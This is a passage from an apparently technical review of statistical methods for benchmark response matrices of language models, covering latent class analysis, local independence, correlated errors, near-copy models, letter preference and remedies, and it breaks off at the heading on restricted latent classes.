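EM in the better program slightly outperformed the new method when there were twice as many respondents as items, but did much worse when there were twice as many items as respondents. On real votes by 94 US senators on 486 questions, the new method put two senators in the wrong party, while EM in poLCA misplaced about 12% of them.

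Senators are an easy case, since the two parties vote very differently. Language models of the same kind also differ in ability, and the method has no term for that. Lyu, Chen and Gu (2024), in *Degree-heterogeneous Latent Class Analysis for High-dimensional Discrete Data*, allow for differences within a class by giving each respondent a multiplier ω:

P(correct on item j) = ω × θ(j, c)

Here θ(j, c) is the probability of success for a typical member of class c. A respondent with half the usual ω has half the usual chance of success on every item. This probably describes multiple-choice tests poorly, because guessing keeps the chance of success on hard items from falling in proportion to ω.

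Both methods, as described for test answers, use only whether each answer is right or wrong. Lee and Gu (2026), in *Beyond Local Independence*, record which option was chosen by giving each option its own column of 1s and 0s. They also allow some dependence between items, but their model of this dependence assumes that the options are ordered, like levels of agreement in a survey, and the letters A to D have no order.

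Choosing the number of classes is also harder in a large matrix. For Luo and colleagues' data, adding a class would improve BIC if it raised the log-likelihood by about 20,800, or only 0.0027 per cell across nearly 7.8 million cells. Splitting the language models into two equal halves would achieve this gain if one half had a 46% chance of success on every item and the other had 54%. Language models differ in ability by much more than this, so selection by BIC could keep adding classes that reflect only differences in ability.

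Lyu and Gu instead count the patterns in the matrix that are too strong to be noise. In the Senate data, the three strongest patterns measured 148.1, 64.4 and 16.6 against a threshold of 63.8, so the rule correctly gave two classes, but by a narrow margin. A continuous ability can also produce strong patterns, so on a benchmark, counting patterns this way could produce separate classes when respondents differ only in degree.

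### Shared wrong answers

Standard latent class analysis treats respondents as independent draws from one population, an assumption that *Sparse Latent Class Analysis For Dichotomous Responses* (2026) states explicitly. The log-likelihood therefore sums over respondents, counting each one as independent evidence. Lyu and Gu treat each respondent's class as a fixed unknown, so they do not need a population, but they still assume that respondents answer independently once their classes are known.

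Language models appear on a leaderboard because somebody built and submitted them. Luo and colleagues took theirs from a pool of 3,732 by combining 50 overlapping draws of 100. Some are versions of the same original model, such as the two variants of Mistral 7B with opposite letter patterns. Luo and colleagues therefore limit their conclusions to the models they analysed. If a class contained 20% of the models in their sample, that figure would have no obvious meaning for language models in general.

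Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two language models choose the same distractor when both are wrong. They compared 349 models on 12,032 items from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and 71 models on 14,042 items from Stanford's HELM leaderboard.

| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement when both are wrong | 42% | 60% |
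| Agreement expected if wrong answers were random | 13% | 33% |
| Added by a shared developer | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Added by a shared base architecture | 7.6 points | Not measured |

The last two rows come from a regression that also accounted for accuracy. On HELM, accuracy mattered more than a shared developer. When two language models were each one standard deviation above average in accuracy, they chose the same wrong answer on about 13 more of every 100 questions that both got wrong. Strong language models therefore tend to make the same mistakes even when different companies built them.

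A latent class model allows for agreement above the random level, so agreement is a problem for the analysis only when it exceeds what the class profile predicts. If the three distractors of an item attract 75%, 15% and 10% of the wrong answers, two language models that choose independently will agree about 60% of the time when both are wrong. One class with a plausible distractor on each item could therefore produce the HELM average.

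Some pairs of language models choose the same wrong answer almost every time they both err. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, were both wrong on about 22% of the HELM items. They chose the same distractor on 99.87% of those 3,100 or so items, so they differed on about four. Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two models. Two Llama models agreed on 97% of their shared errors, probably because Meta built one from the other.

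Shared errors also show which language models belong to the same family. Bradley grouped 37 language models by the wrong answers they had in common on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Anthropic's models formed one cluster, and most of the Llama family formed another. *LLM DNA* (2025) reconstructs a family tree of 305 language models from their behaviour and also places members of the same family together. Latent class analysis might well find the same families. Their members could share a strategy, but they could also have the same gaps in knowledge because they share training data.

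Faulty items also produce agreement. In Bradley's data, at least 36 of the 37 language models chose the same "wrong" answer on seven items. Six of these items had a mistaken answer key or more than one correct option.

Shared errors cause a different problem in the layout that treats language models as raters, because the models are then the columns and the errors they share directly violate local independence. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, note that estimators of the Dawid–Skene type usually assume independent errors and break down when language models share errors. A popular wrong answer can then be mistaken for the correct one. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) drops the independence assumption, because language models have training data and methods in common, and as a result can give only a range for the quantities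 it estimates.

### When near-copies form a class

Near-copies of one language model can form a separate class. Suppose that the existing classes of a model fitted to Luo and colleagues' matrix give each recorded answer a typical probability of 0.61. The log-probability of a whole row is then about −2,850. If eight rows are identical, a new class with a profile of 0s and 1s can reproduce them exactly. Each of these rows then has a log-probability of ln(8 ÷ 1,348), or about −5. The total gain is roughly 22,700, which exceeds the 20,800 needed to justify another class under BIC. If each copy instead differs from a common pattern on a random 5% of items, 13 copies are enough. The new class would be small and have a very distinctive profile, and its members' average posterior probability would be close to 1, but it would amount to one language model counted several times.

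Copies also inflate the evidence for other classes. In the earlier example of five four-option items and 1,000 respondents, an extra class had to raise the log-likelihood by about 55 to be accepted under BIC, so a class that raised it by 20 would fail. If every row appeared five times, that class would raise the log-likelihood by 100, while the requirement would grow only to 68. The class would now be accepted, although the copies add no information. The bootstrap test has the same weakness because it generates the rows of its artificial data sets independently, without copying any.

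Near-copies of a model also change the class sizes. If 30 of 100 language models favour a particular answer letter, and developers then upload 50 slightly altered versions of one of them that favour it too, the class grows from 30% to 53% of the respondents.

One remedy is to keep a single language model from each family and check whether the same classes still appear. Another is to resample whole families when estimating uncertainty, much as Ding resampled students before items because results from the same student were not independent. Both remedies require the analyst to know which models are in the same family, and public records can be incomplete, as the Google and Writer pair suggests. Removing language models because they answer alike is risky, since members of a real class answer alike too. Chance disagreements can help distinguish near-copies from independent members of a class.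 If class members have an even chance of getting an item right, two independent members should disagree on it half the time, whereas near-copies will almost always agree. The check is weak if most of the probabilities in the class's profile are close to 0 or 1.

Keeping one language model per family would still not make the rows independent. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers to judge true and false statements from the internal activity of 15 language models. The average correlation between errors was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. They also cite a finding that nine leading language models used as judges provided only as much information as about two independent votes. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) similarly calculates that 27 variants of one language model count as between 5 and 19 independent attempts in a test of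 whether the best variant really beats a competitor, depending on how closely their results are correlated. No comparable figure exists for latent class analysis, but the 1,348 rows of Luo and colleagues' matrix are probably equivalent to far fewer independent respondents.

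## Where local independence fails for language models

Local independence requires that, within a latent class, answers to different items (the columns of the response matrix) be independent of one another. Tests of language models can violate this in ways that tests of pupils rarely do. An evaluator may leave earlier answers in the prompt, reuse one random seed for a whole pass through the test, or put the same example questions before every item. Near-copies of a model cause a separate problem, which is dependence between the rows.

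### A repeated answer counted as new evidence

In the earlier five-item test, a respondent who answered A, A, C, A, A had an 88% posterior probability of belonging to the letter class. Suppose this respondent is a language model that can see its earlier answers, and that its answer to item 4 repeats its answer to item 2. It will then choose A on item 4 whichever class it belongs to, so item 4 adds no evidence about the class.

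| Item | Answer | Letter ÷ content, if independent | Letter ÷ content, if item 4 repeats item 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | A | 17 | 17 |
| 3 | C | 1/17 | 1/17 |
| 4 | A | 17 | 1 |
| 5 | A | 1 | 1 |
| Product | | 17 | 1 |
| Posterior for letter class | | 0.88 | 0.30 |

The correct posterior is 0.30, the same as the letter class's share of all respondents. An analyst who assumes local independence counts the copied answer as a second piece of evidence and gets 0.88. One more copied A, on another item where A is a distractor, would raise that above 0.99.

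Occasional copying also distorts the posterior. Suppose the language model repeats its earlier letter half the time and otherwise answers item 4 afresh. A member of the content class who chose A on item 2 will then choose it again with probability 0.525, and a member of the letter class with probability 0.925. The ratio of these probabilities is about 1.8 instead of 17, so the correct posterior is 0.43, but the fitted model would still give 0.88.

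### How dependence creates extra classes

A latent class model can explain an association between items only by dividing the respondents. Suppose each member of a class has an even chance of getting item 2 right, and gets item 4 right exactly when they get item 2 right. The analyst can remove this association by splitting the class into respondents who got both items right and respondents who got both wrong. The two new classes have the same probabilities on every other item, so the split reflects a link between two items rather than a real difference between groups of respondents.

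If there are several real classes, each may need to be split to account for dependence between items. *Domain Latent Class Models* (Bowers and Culpepper, 2022) gives an example in which one dependent pair of items doubles the number of classes. In the extreme case, a model with a separate class for every possible answer pattern removes all dependence but explains nothing.

The usual criteria for choosing the number of classes can favour a split of this kind. With 1,000 respondents and five items scored right or wrong, adding a class improves BIC if it raises the log-likelihood by more than about 21. Splitting the imaginary class raises it by 1,000 × ln 2, or about 693. A correlation of only 0.21 between the two items would raise it enough to improve BIC.

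A single pair of dependent items is less likely to produce an extra class in a long benchmark, because each class adds so many parameters. In Luo and colleagues' matrix, a new class would have to raise the log-likelihood by about 20,800, and one duplicated item could contribute at most 934. But a block of 24 items could reach the threshold if each language model had an even chance of getting them all right or all wrong.

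*Beyond the number of classes* (Oberski, 2015) shows an artefact of this kind in real data. A Dutch survey asked 9,510 people on three occasions whether they had voted in the 2006 election, and on two later occasions whether they had voted in 2010. BIC selected four classes, which is also the number of possible voting patterns (both elections, neither, only 2006 or only 2010). But no class matched people who voted only in 2006. Instead, 10% of the respondents were in a class of people who at first claimed to have voted and became more likely over the years to admit that they had not.

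One possible cause is that people remember their earlier answers and try to be consistent. A language model can also give answers consistent with its earlier ones when those are in the prompt. Oberski replaced the four classes with two hidden variables, one for each election, and added terms that directly linked two pairs of answers. This model fitted adequately and had a clear interpretation. *Community detection in subject-subject networks from psychometrics data* (2026) notes, however, that researchers still often add classes when a model fits poorly.

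### Tests on pairs of items

For a latent class model, the simplest check is the bivariate residual. The analyst fits the model, works out how many respondents it predicts for each combination of answers to two items, and compares these numbers with the observed ones:

bivariate residual = Σ (observed − predicted)² ÷ predicted

The sum has one term for each combination of answers, so it has four terms for two right-or-wrong items and 16 for two four-option items. In the survey of journal readers, a model with a single class predicts 200 readers of both journals, 300 of A only, 200 of B only and 300 of neither. The observed numbers were 260, 240, 140 and 360. Each differs from the prediction by 60, so the residual is 3,600 × (1/200 + 1/300 + 1/200 + 1/300) = 60. With the right two classes, the residual would be zero.

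The chi-square distribution that analysts often assume for the residual is a poor approximation, as Oberski, van Kollenburg and Vermunt (2013) found in *A Monte Carlo evaluation of three methods to detect local dependence*. It is safer to compare the residual with residuals from data simulated from the fitted model, as in the bootstrap test for the number of classes.

A benchmark of 500 items has 124,750 pairs, and a test at the 5% level would flag about 6,200 of them even if every pair were independent, so the analyst has to correct for multiple testing. The residual also doesn't show whether two items agree too often or too seldom. *The Expected Parameter Change (EPC) for Local Dependence Assessment in Binary Data* (Oberski and Vermunt, 2018) describes a statistic that estimates both the size and direction of the dependence.

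For item response models, the usual check is Q3, which Wendy Yen introduced in 1984. It takes three steps:

1. Fit the model and estimate each respondent's ability.
2. For each answer, subtract the predicted probability of success from the 1 or 0 observed. A respondent with a predicted probability of 0.6 has a residual of 0.4 if right and −0.6 if wrong.
3. For each pair of items, calculate the correlation between their residuals across respondents.

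Even under local independence, Q3 averages below zero, because the ability estimates come from the same answers and a respondent's residuals tend to cancel out. *Examining Clinical Opinion and Experience Regarding Utilization of Plain Radiography*, a survey of chiropractors, quotes Yen's guidance to expect an average of about −1 ÷ (n − 1) for n items, which is −0.25 for five items and −0.01 for 100.

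A common rule flags a pair of items whose Q3 is more than 0.2 above the average of all pairs. *Rasch analysis for development and reduction of Symptom Questionnaire for Visual Dysfunctions* attributes the rule to simulations by Christensen and colleagues, who also said that no single cut-off suits every test. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) instead uses a bootstrap to set a cut-off that 5% of pairs would exceed if local independence held.

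### A test for weak dependence across many items

A test on one pair of items can miss dependence that is weak but affects many items. With 100 respondents, chance alone produces correlations of around 0.1, so a true correlation of 0.025 can't be detected in any single pair, but it can be detected when 173 items all share it.

The tool for this is the table of correlations between every pair of items. Its eigenvalues measure how much of the variation in the answers follows each of a series of patterns. The eigenvector that goes with each eigenvalue gives every item a loading, which is large if the item follows the pattern strongly. If n items all have a true correlation of κ with one another, the largest eigenvalue of the true correlation matrix is

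1 + (n − 1) × κ

For 173 items and κ = 0.025, this is 5.3. Without any correlation it would be 1.

Real data also contain noise, which spreads the eigenvalues even when the items are independent. In large matrices, noise alone produces eigenvalues up to an edge of about

(1 + √(items ÷ respondents))²

An eigenvalue above this edge suggests that some items are right or wrong together more often than chance allows.

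In a sample of language models, differences in ability alone make all the items correlate, because strong models get most items right and weak ones get few. These correlations produce one large eigenvalue and can produce a second, because items of similar difficulty correlate more strongly than items of very different difficulty. The analyst therefore compares the real data with data simulated from an item response model with one ability, rather than with independent items. The analyst fits this model, simulates many data sets from it, and checks whether the second and later eigenvalues of the real data are larger than the simulated ones.

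The result can depend on which statistical model the analyst simulates from. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) found the same problem in measuring how similar language models are. Much of their apparent similarity disappeared once the comparison allowed items to differ in difficulty.

### Shared seeds and shared examples

Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, used eigenvalues to find out why language models get certain items right or wrong together. The first experiments used repeated passes by a single language model. The model's knowledge is the same on every pass, so only something the items share within a pass can link their answers.

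Twelve runs drew each answer independently with its own random seed. They covered five language models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and three benchmarks: MMLU, HellaSwag (sentence completion) and GSM8K (mathematics). Each run had 30 to 100 passes, and Ali kept only items that the language model got right on 5% to 95% of them. No run had an eigenvalue above the edge, which agrees with the earlier derivation that such passes form a single class.

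Of three more runs, one used the same seed for every item in a pass. The other two put the same five example questions, with their answers, before every item in a pass, and drew a new set for each pass. The table compares these three runs with two of the independent runs, all on MMLU with 100 passes.

| Run | Items kept | Edge | Largest eigenvalue | Eigenvalues above edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, independent | 43 | 2.74 | 2.56 | 0 |
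| Llama-3-8B, independent | 173 | 5.36 | 4.97 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, shared seed | 41 | 2.69 | 10.00 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, shared examples | 93 | 3.86 | 4.77 | 2 |
| Llama-3-8B, shared examples | 264 | 6.89 | 11.31 | 2 |

A shared seed can make a language model's answers to different items related because of how the software picks a token. At each step, the software draws a random number for every possible token, divides the token's probability by that number and chooses the token with the largest result. If all the items in a pass use the same random numbers, a small number for "B" favours B on all of them. The model then does better on items whose correct answer is B and worse on the rest. These gains and losses roughly cancel, so the total scores look normal, but the share of answers going to each letter varied from pass to pass nearly 12 times as much as it would have if the answers were unrelated.

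A latent class analysis of these passes might well find one class that favours A and another that favours B. The classes would look like two strategies, but the random number generator alone would have produced them.

Llama-3-8B tended to copy the letters of the example answers, so it answered A more often on passes where more of the example answers were A. Qwen2.5-7B didn't copy the letters, but its answers were still more alike on two passes that shared an example than on two that didn't.

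The clean result for independent draws does not rule out small groups of linked items. In simulations with Llama-3-8B's 173 items, the test always detected a weak factor that affected every item and produced correlations of about 0.025. With Qwen2.5-7B's 43 items, it detected the same factor 47% of the time. When a factor affected only nine items, the test detected it in at most a quarter of the simulations, even when the correlations were about 0.1.

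### Letter preference across 24 language models

Ali then gave 500 MMLU items to 24 language models from ten families. Each language model answered every item four times, with the options shifted by zero, one, two or three letters. An option originally labelled B became C, then D, then A.

In the original order, some language models were right and others wrong on 460 of the items. The first eigenvector of these items reflected ability, and the language models' scores on it had a correlation of 0.94 with their accuracy. The second eigenvalue was 49.9, above the 99th percentile of simulations from three one-ability models that allowed for guessing. One of these simulated guesses using each language model's own letter preference.

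Rotating the answer options made it possible to tell whether this second pattern came from the letters or the content. If an item's key moves from B to C, a loading that came from the item's content should stay the same, while one that came from the letter should become like the loadings of items whose key was originally C. The new loadings had correlations of 0.60 to 0.64 with the predictions based on the letter, and −0.06 to 0.16 with the items' own earlier loadings. The pattern therefore followed the letter, even though the matrix recorded only whether each answer was right or wrong.

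Most of the effect came from one small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, which answered A in 81% of its replies in the original order. It was accurate when the key was A and did worse than random guessing when the key was any other letter. Removing Llama-3.2-1B lowered the second eigenvalue from 49.9 to 35.0, which was within the range of the one-ability simulations. Removing any other one model left the second eigenvalue between 47.1 and 52.4. Some excess remained in the later eigenvalues after Llama-3.2-1B was removed, and the third eigenvector still grouped items partly by their key.

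One language model can have this much influence because the sample contains only 24. In a sample of thousands, a pattern this strong would appear only if a whole group of models shared the same preference.

Ali also tried a version in which letter preference affects every answer, including answers a language model partly knows. A combined test of the second, third and fourth eigenvalues did not reject this version (p = 0.079), but the second eigenvalue alone was still improbably high (p = 0.010). This version also failed to reproduce how often language models were right in exactly one rotation or in all four. Letter preference explains most of the pattern, but it probably works in a more complicated way than in any of these statistical models.

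### Counting only items that are right in all four rotations

A stricter scoring rule removes much of the effect. It counts an item as correct only if the language model is right in all four rotations. Take a language model that guesses A with probability 0.9 and each other letter with probability 0.033. In the original order, it has a 90% chance of being right on an item whose key is A and a 3.3% chance on any other. Over the four rotations, the key of every item takes each letter once, so the chance of being right every time is

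0.9 × 0.033 × 0.033 × 0.033

or about 1 in 30,000, and it is the same for all items. For a language model that guesses evenly, the chance is (1/4)⁴, or 1 in 256, and no fixed letter preference can give a higher one. Guesses therefore no longer make items with the same key look related.

Under this rule, the language models differed on 391 items. The second eigenvalue was 29.0, close to the median of 28.2 in simulations with a single ability. The combined test still showed a slight excess in the third and fourth eigenvalues, with p-values of 0.026 and 0.041 against the two one-ability models that suited these data. After a correction for the test's tendency to reject too often, the p-values ranged from 0.017 to 0.057.

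This remaining excess seems to come largely from near-copies. Phi-3-mini and Phi-3.5-mini were right and wrong on the same questions more often than their abilities predicted, and so were Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The excess was no longer significant when Ali kept only one language model from each group of close relatives, whichever ones were kept. It remained significant in all 24 trials that removed five other language models at random. Removing Llama-3.2-1B alone also made the excess narrowly non-significant at the 5% level, so some letter preference may have remained after the rule was applied.

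Despite these results, the 24 language models may still differ in more than one ability. In further simulations, Ali gave the models a second ability that affected only the 125 science and mathematics items. The test detected this ability more than 90% of the time when it was as strong as the first, but only about 20% of the time when it was half as strong. The test could therefore have missed a modest difference in what the language models know or in how they work.

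### Whether low Q3 values contradict these results

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) reached a more reassuring conclusion in a much larger study, *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, first released in November 2025. They fitted item response models to the leaderboard results of several thousand language models on five benchmarks and calculated Q3. The last two columns give the share of item pairs whose Q3 exceeded the average by more than 0.20 and 0.30.

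| Benchmark | Average Q3 | Above 0.20 | Above 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| HellaSwag | 0.004 | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| WinoGrande | 0.007 | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| ARC | 0.011 | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| TruthfulQA | 0.011 | 2.1% | 0.6% |

Li and colleagues concluded that local independence holds reasonably well for a benchmark as a whole. They suggested that the few strongly dependent pairs of questions probably share a template or a topic.

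An average Q3 near zero is weak evidence of local independence, because positive and negative correlations can cancel. For example, a test might have 500 items, with each of the four letters the correct answer to 125 of them. If letter preference produces a Q3 of 0.06 between items with the same correct letter and −0.02 between items with different ones, the average over all pairs is almost exactly zero and no pair comes near 0.20. But the largest eigenvalue of the Q3 matrix is about 11, and with 4,000 independent respondents, noise alone would seldom produce one above 1.8. The Q3 results are therefore compatible with a widespread letter preference, except on GSM8K, which has no answer options.

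The cut-off of 0.20 is also very lenient for a sample this large. With the 3,467 language models used for HellaSwag, chance produces correlations of only about 0.017, so even a Q3 of 0.05 would be hard to explain by chance if the models were independent.

Strong dependence in even 1% of item pairs can matter. Li and colleagues fitted HellaSwag's 5,600 items in 50 separate subsets of about 112 to save computing time. If they calculated Q3 within the subsets, each item had on average about one strongly dependent partner among the other 111. They would also have checked only about 2% of all the pairs in the benchmark, and would have missed any dependence between near-duplicates in different subsets.

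The two studies therefore do not conflict. The Q3 figures suggest that strong links between individual items are uncommon, and Ali's test tends to miss small clusters of such links. However, Ali's test can find weak links across hundreds of items, which a cut-off for single pairs would not detect. The samples also differ, so a single language model could produce most of Ali's result but would hardly affect an analysis of several thousand models.

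In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) drew a less favourable conclusion from the same public leaderboard that Li and colleagues used. They tried six explanations for the answers of more than 4,000 language models, ranging from a single general ability to a general ability plus a separate ability for each benchmark. For each pair of items, they tested whether the fit would improve if the answers could remain correlated after accounting for ability. Significant dependence remained under all six. However, even slight dependence is statistically significant in a sample this large, and Hardy and colleagues warn that many of the models are modified versions of a few originals.

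### Remedies and what they cost

The right remedy depends on what the items share.

| Source of dependence | Remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier answers in the prompt | A separate call for each item | Shared text has to be processed again for every item |
| One random seed for a whole pass | A separate seed for each answer | Comparisons that rely on shared random numbers are lost |
| Examples that change from pass to pass | One fixed set of examples | The set influences every answer in the same way |
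| Letter preference | Rotating the options | Four times as many answers |
| Shared passages, templates or near-duplicate items | Merging items or adding direct-effect terms | More parameters |

Using separate calls and seeds is easy and makes the answers of one language model independent. Items can still be dependent across a sample of language models, because several may lack the same piece of knowledge. In *Circuits of LLM Classifiers*, Khalaf, Vithana and colleagues (2026) similarly note that separate calls about the same prompt can be independent even though the errors of different language models are correlated across prompts.

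Rotating the answer options causes problems beyond the extra computing. In Ali's data, 23 of the 500 items had options such as "both A and B", whose meaning changes when the letters move. An unreadable reply in any rotation also spoils the whole item, so although only 1.3% of the replies were unreadable, they affected 217 items.

Similar items are harder to deal with because the analyst first has to find them. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, represented the meaning of each question as a list of numbers and checked whether the questions formed clusters. They found some clustering in every benchmark they examined, including MMLU, HellaSwag and GSM8K. In four collections of prompts designed to make language models misbehave, treating every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.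 These collections were not multiple-choice tests, so the factor may differ for ordinary benchmarks. Similar wording doesn't prove local dependence, so the analyst still needs to test the answers for it.

Once the analyst knows which items depend on each other within a class, they can merge those items into one larger item whose options are the combinations of answers. In the example at the start of this section, merging items 2 and 4 makes "A on both" a single answer. Its probability is 0.05 in the content class and 0.85 in the letter class, so the model counts the factor of 17 only once and gives the correct posterior of 0.30.

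Merging items has the disadvantage that the number of answer combinations grows quickly. Merging two four-option items raises the number of probabilities needed per class from 6 to 15, and merging five raises it from 15 to 1,023. For larger groups, it may be better to keep one item and drop the rest. Bowers and Culpepper's program searches for groups to merge while it fits the classes, so the analyst doesn't have to choose them by hand.

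A direct-effect term keeps the items separate and lets two of them remain associated within a class. It adds one parameter for a pair of right-or-wrong items and nine for a pair of four-option items. The analyst can't add a term for every pair, because the model would become unstable or impossible to identify. Oberski added terms one at a time, refitting the model and recalculating the bivariate residuals after each one. This is practical for the 10 pairs in the Dutch survey but laborious for the 124,750 pairs in a 500-item benchmark.

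If many items share a passage, an item response model can include an additional ability for that passage. *Item Response Theory* (2021) describes this approach and another that represents the remaining links between items as a network and doesn't require the analyst to know the groups of items beforehand.

### When the dependence is the strategy

Some of these remedies would remove strategies that the analysis is meant to find. Letter preference interferes with measuring knowledge, but it is also one of the clearest examples of a strategy that ignores the content of the items. Ali's second eigenvector in effect detected it. Copying earlier answers is also a strategy, and a language model cannot use it if each item is sent in a separate call.

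Oberski's advice for surveys applies here: the analyst should represent dependence with its own hidden variable if it is of interest, and use direct-effect terms only if it is not. To test for copying, an evaluator could run the same items once in a shared conversation and once in separate calls, then compare the answers. Bowers and Culpepper's method allows items to be linked in one class and independent in another, which would suit a sample where only some language models copy.

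To detect letter preference, the evaluator can rotate the options and record the letter chosen each time, instead of applying the all-four rule. Suppose an item's key starts at B. A language model that always answers A is right only in the last rotation, so the rule gives it a zero. The rule also gives a zero to a model that consistently prefers the distractor that starts at C. The recorded letters distinguish the two models, because the first answers A, A, A, A, while the second answers C, D, A, B, choosing the same content as it moves.

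The four replies are locally dependent because they concern the same item, so the analyst should merge them into one item. The replies can combine in 256 ways, but most of the evidence about letter preference is in whether the language model chose the same option every time, the same letter every time, or neither. A merged item with these three values needs only two probabilities per class, while a single four-option answer needs three.

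## Hidden structure found in benchmark answers

No published study appears to have fitted a plain latent class model to benchmark answers to find language models' strategies. Researchers have applied latent classes to language models for other purposes. *Latent Class Analysis of Digital Content Use Contexts in AI-Generated Synthetic Personas* sorted fictional people, and *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) used a latent class model to correct errors in language models' repeated classifications. Researchers looking for hidden structure in benchmark answers have mostly used clustering, maps and skill profiles.

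*BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, groups 21 language models by which multiple-choice items they get right. It compares each pair with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two language models with given accuracies would both be right or both be wrong if their results were unrelated. A clustering program then joined the most similar language models step by step, which produced three main groups and left several ungrouped.

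Groups found this way need not differ in strategy, because κ also depends on ability and item difficulty. Suppose two respondents each have a 90% chance of success on the easy half of a test and a 10% chance on the hard half. Their κ is about 0.64, even though their results on any given item are independent. A third respondent who guesses throughout has a κ of about zero with both. In *BioEVAL*, some language models with low accuracy had a κ near zero with the competent ones, which guessing alone could explain.

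### A map of language models and items

Luo and colleagues allow for ability and difficulty before they look for further structure. Their latent space item response model extends the Rasch model with a map that contains both language models and items:

ln(P ÷ (1 − P)) = θ(m) − β(j) − d(m, j)

P is the probability that language model m gets item j right, θ(m) is the model's overall performance, and β(j) is the item's difficulty. The new term, d(m, j), is the distance between the model and the item on a two-dimensional map. If θ(m) − β(j) is 2, P is 82% at a distance of 0.5 and 38% at a distance of 2.5.

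The program estimates the positions from the BIG-Bench Hard response matrix, without using the tasks or the correct answers. Items end up close together if the same language models do unexpectedly well on them. Luo and colleagues coloured the map by correct answer and found that the 250 items of the Navigation task formed two separate clusters, one with the 145 items whose correct answer is "No" and the other with the 105 whose correct answer is "Yes". Web of Lies, the task on which BgGPT and Hebrew-Gemma had opposite results, split in the same way.

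To measure this clustering, they took each item's ten nearest neighbours from the same task and calculated how often these shared its correct answer. They rescaled the result so that 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 means all the neighbours share the answer. They then refitted the map with an extra term, δ(m, k), which lets language model m do better or worse on items whose correct answer is k. The last column shows a third version, with a separate effect for each combination of task and answer.

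| Type of correct answer | Items | Map alone | With answer effects | With separate effects per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or No | 937 | 0.96 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| True or False | 250 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Valid or Invalid | 250 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Letter | 4,074 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| Number | 250 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

Much of the structure on the original map therefore follows the correct answers, but some of the rest is also real. In a separate test with 100 language models, Luo and colleagues hid about a tenth of the results at a time and predicted them from the others. Adding the map to a model that already had separate effects for each task and answer raised the typical probability given to the true result from 70.2% to 71.7%, and predictions improved in all ten rounds. This remaining structure could come from differences in knowledge as easily as from differences in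 strategy.

The clusters on the map are groups of items, so they don't imply two classes of language models. Every Navigation item has one of two correct answers. If models differ in how readily they answer "Yes", the items will separate into two groups even if that readiness varies smoothly across models.

### Ranks without the answer effects

In the study, the scores of the Phi-3 variant and the DeepSeek version of Llama differ by 14, although exactly one of them is right on 2,158 items. Luo and colleagues ranked all 1,348 language models twice from the same fitted model, once with each language model's average answer effect included in its score and once without it.

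| | Phi-3 variant | DeepSeek version |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer effect | +0.838 | −1.302 |
| Rank with the effect | 396 | 344 |
| Rank without the effect | 814 | 97 |

A language model's average answer effect depends on where zero is set, so we can't conclude from it that the Phi-3 variant owed its score to a preference for certain answers. If we add 1 to all of a language model's answer effects and subtract 1 from its overall performance, every prediction stays the same. Luo and colleagues set the zero point by making each language model's 41 answer effects add up to zero, counting each correct answer once however many items it has.

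This choice gives some items far more influence than others. Seventeen of the 41 answers are numbers that occur only in the Object Counting task, so its 250 items, which are 4% of the benchmark, supply 41% of the effects that must sum to zero. The DeepSeek version's effects on these items average about +1.4, so its other effects must average roughly −1, which accounts for much of its negative total. If every item counted equally, the average answer effect would be zero for every language model, and removing it would not change any ranks.

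The ranks of 814 and 97 are therefore closer to ranks on a reweighted benchmark than to ranks with letter preference removed. They also depend on how finely the statistical model divides the answers. With separate effects for each task and answer, the Phi-3 variant ranks 615th and the DeepSeek version 229th. The disagreement on 2,158 items is counted from the original records, so it does not depend on any of these choices.

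### Scoring labels and moving them

Because the BIG-Bench Hard matrix does not record the chosen options, Luo and colleagues investigated the choices in a second evaluation, with 18 open-weight language models (whose parameters anyone can download) and 2,399 items from four benchmarks. They compared three procedures:

1. Show the options without labels and choose the option whose wording is most probable.
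2. Show the options with labels such as A and B, and again choose by wording.
3. Show the same labelled options and choose the most probable label.

Switching from the second procedure to the third raised the clustering measure by 0.063 (95% interval 0.04 to 0.09) for 17 of the language models. Including the eighteenth, the very small SmolLM2-360M, increased the difference to 0.091. Showing labels without scoring them had little effect, so the extra clustering came from scoring the labels. Letter preference could explain this, but so could a difference in how the procedures treat long options, because Luo and colleagues did not correct the probability of an option's wording for its length.

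They also tried to remove the label effects statistically. Before the correction, the ranking of the 17 language models by label scoring had a correlation of 0.980 with their ranking by wording when the options had no labels. After the correction, it was 0.882. Estimating and subtracting a response habit can therefore move a ranking further from the one another scoring procedure would give.

Reassigning the labels while leaving the options' wording and order unchanged tested the habit directly. Over 43,182 choices, 18 language models kept the same option 57% of the time, the same label 19% of the time, and neither 24% of the time. Fifteen of the models kept the option more often than the label.

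This is evidence against a strong label preference in most of these language models, but not against a position preference. A language model that always chooses the first option would also appear to keep its option. Ali's rotation test moved the label and the position together, so neither test isolates the effect of position.

### Skills as restricted latent classes

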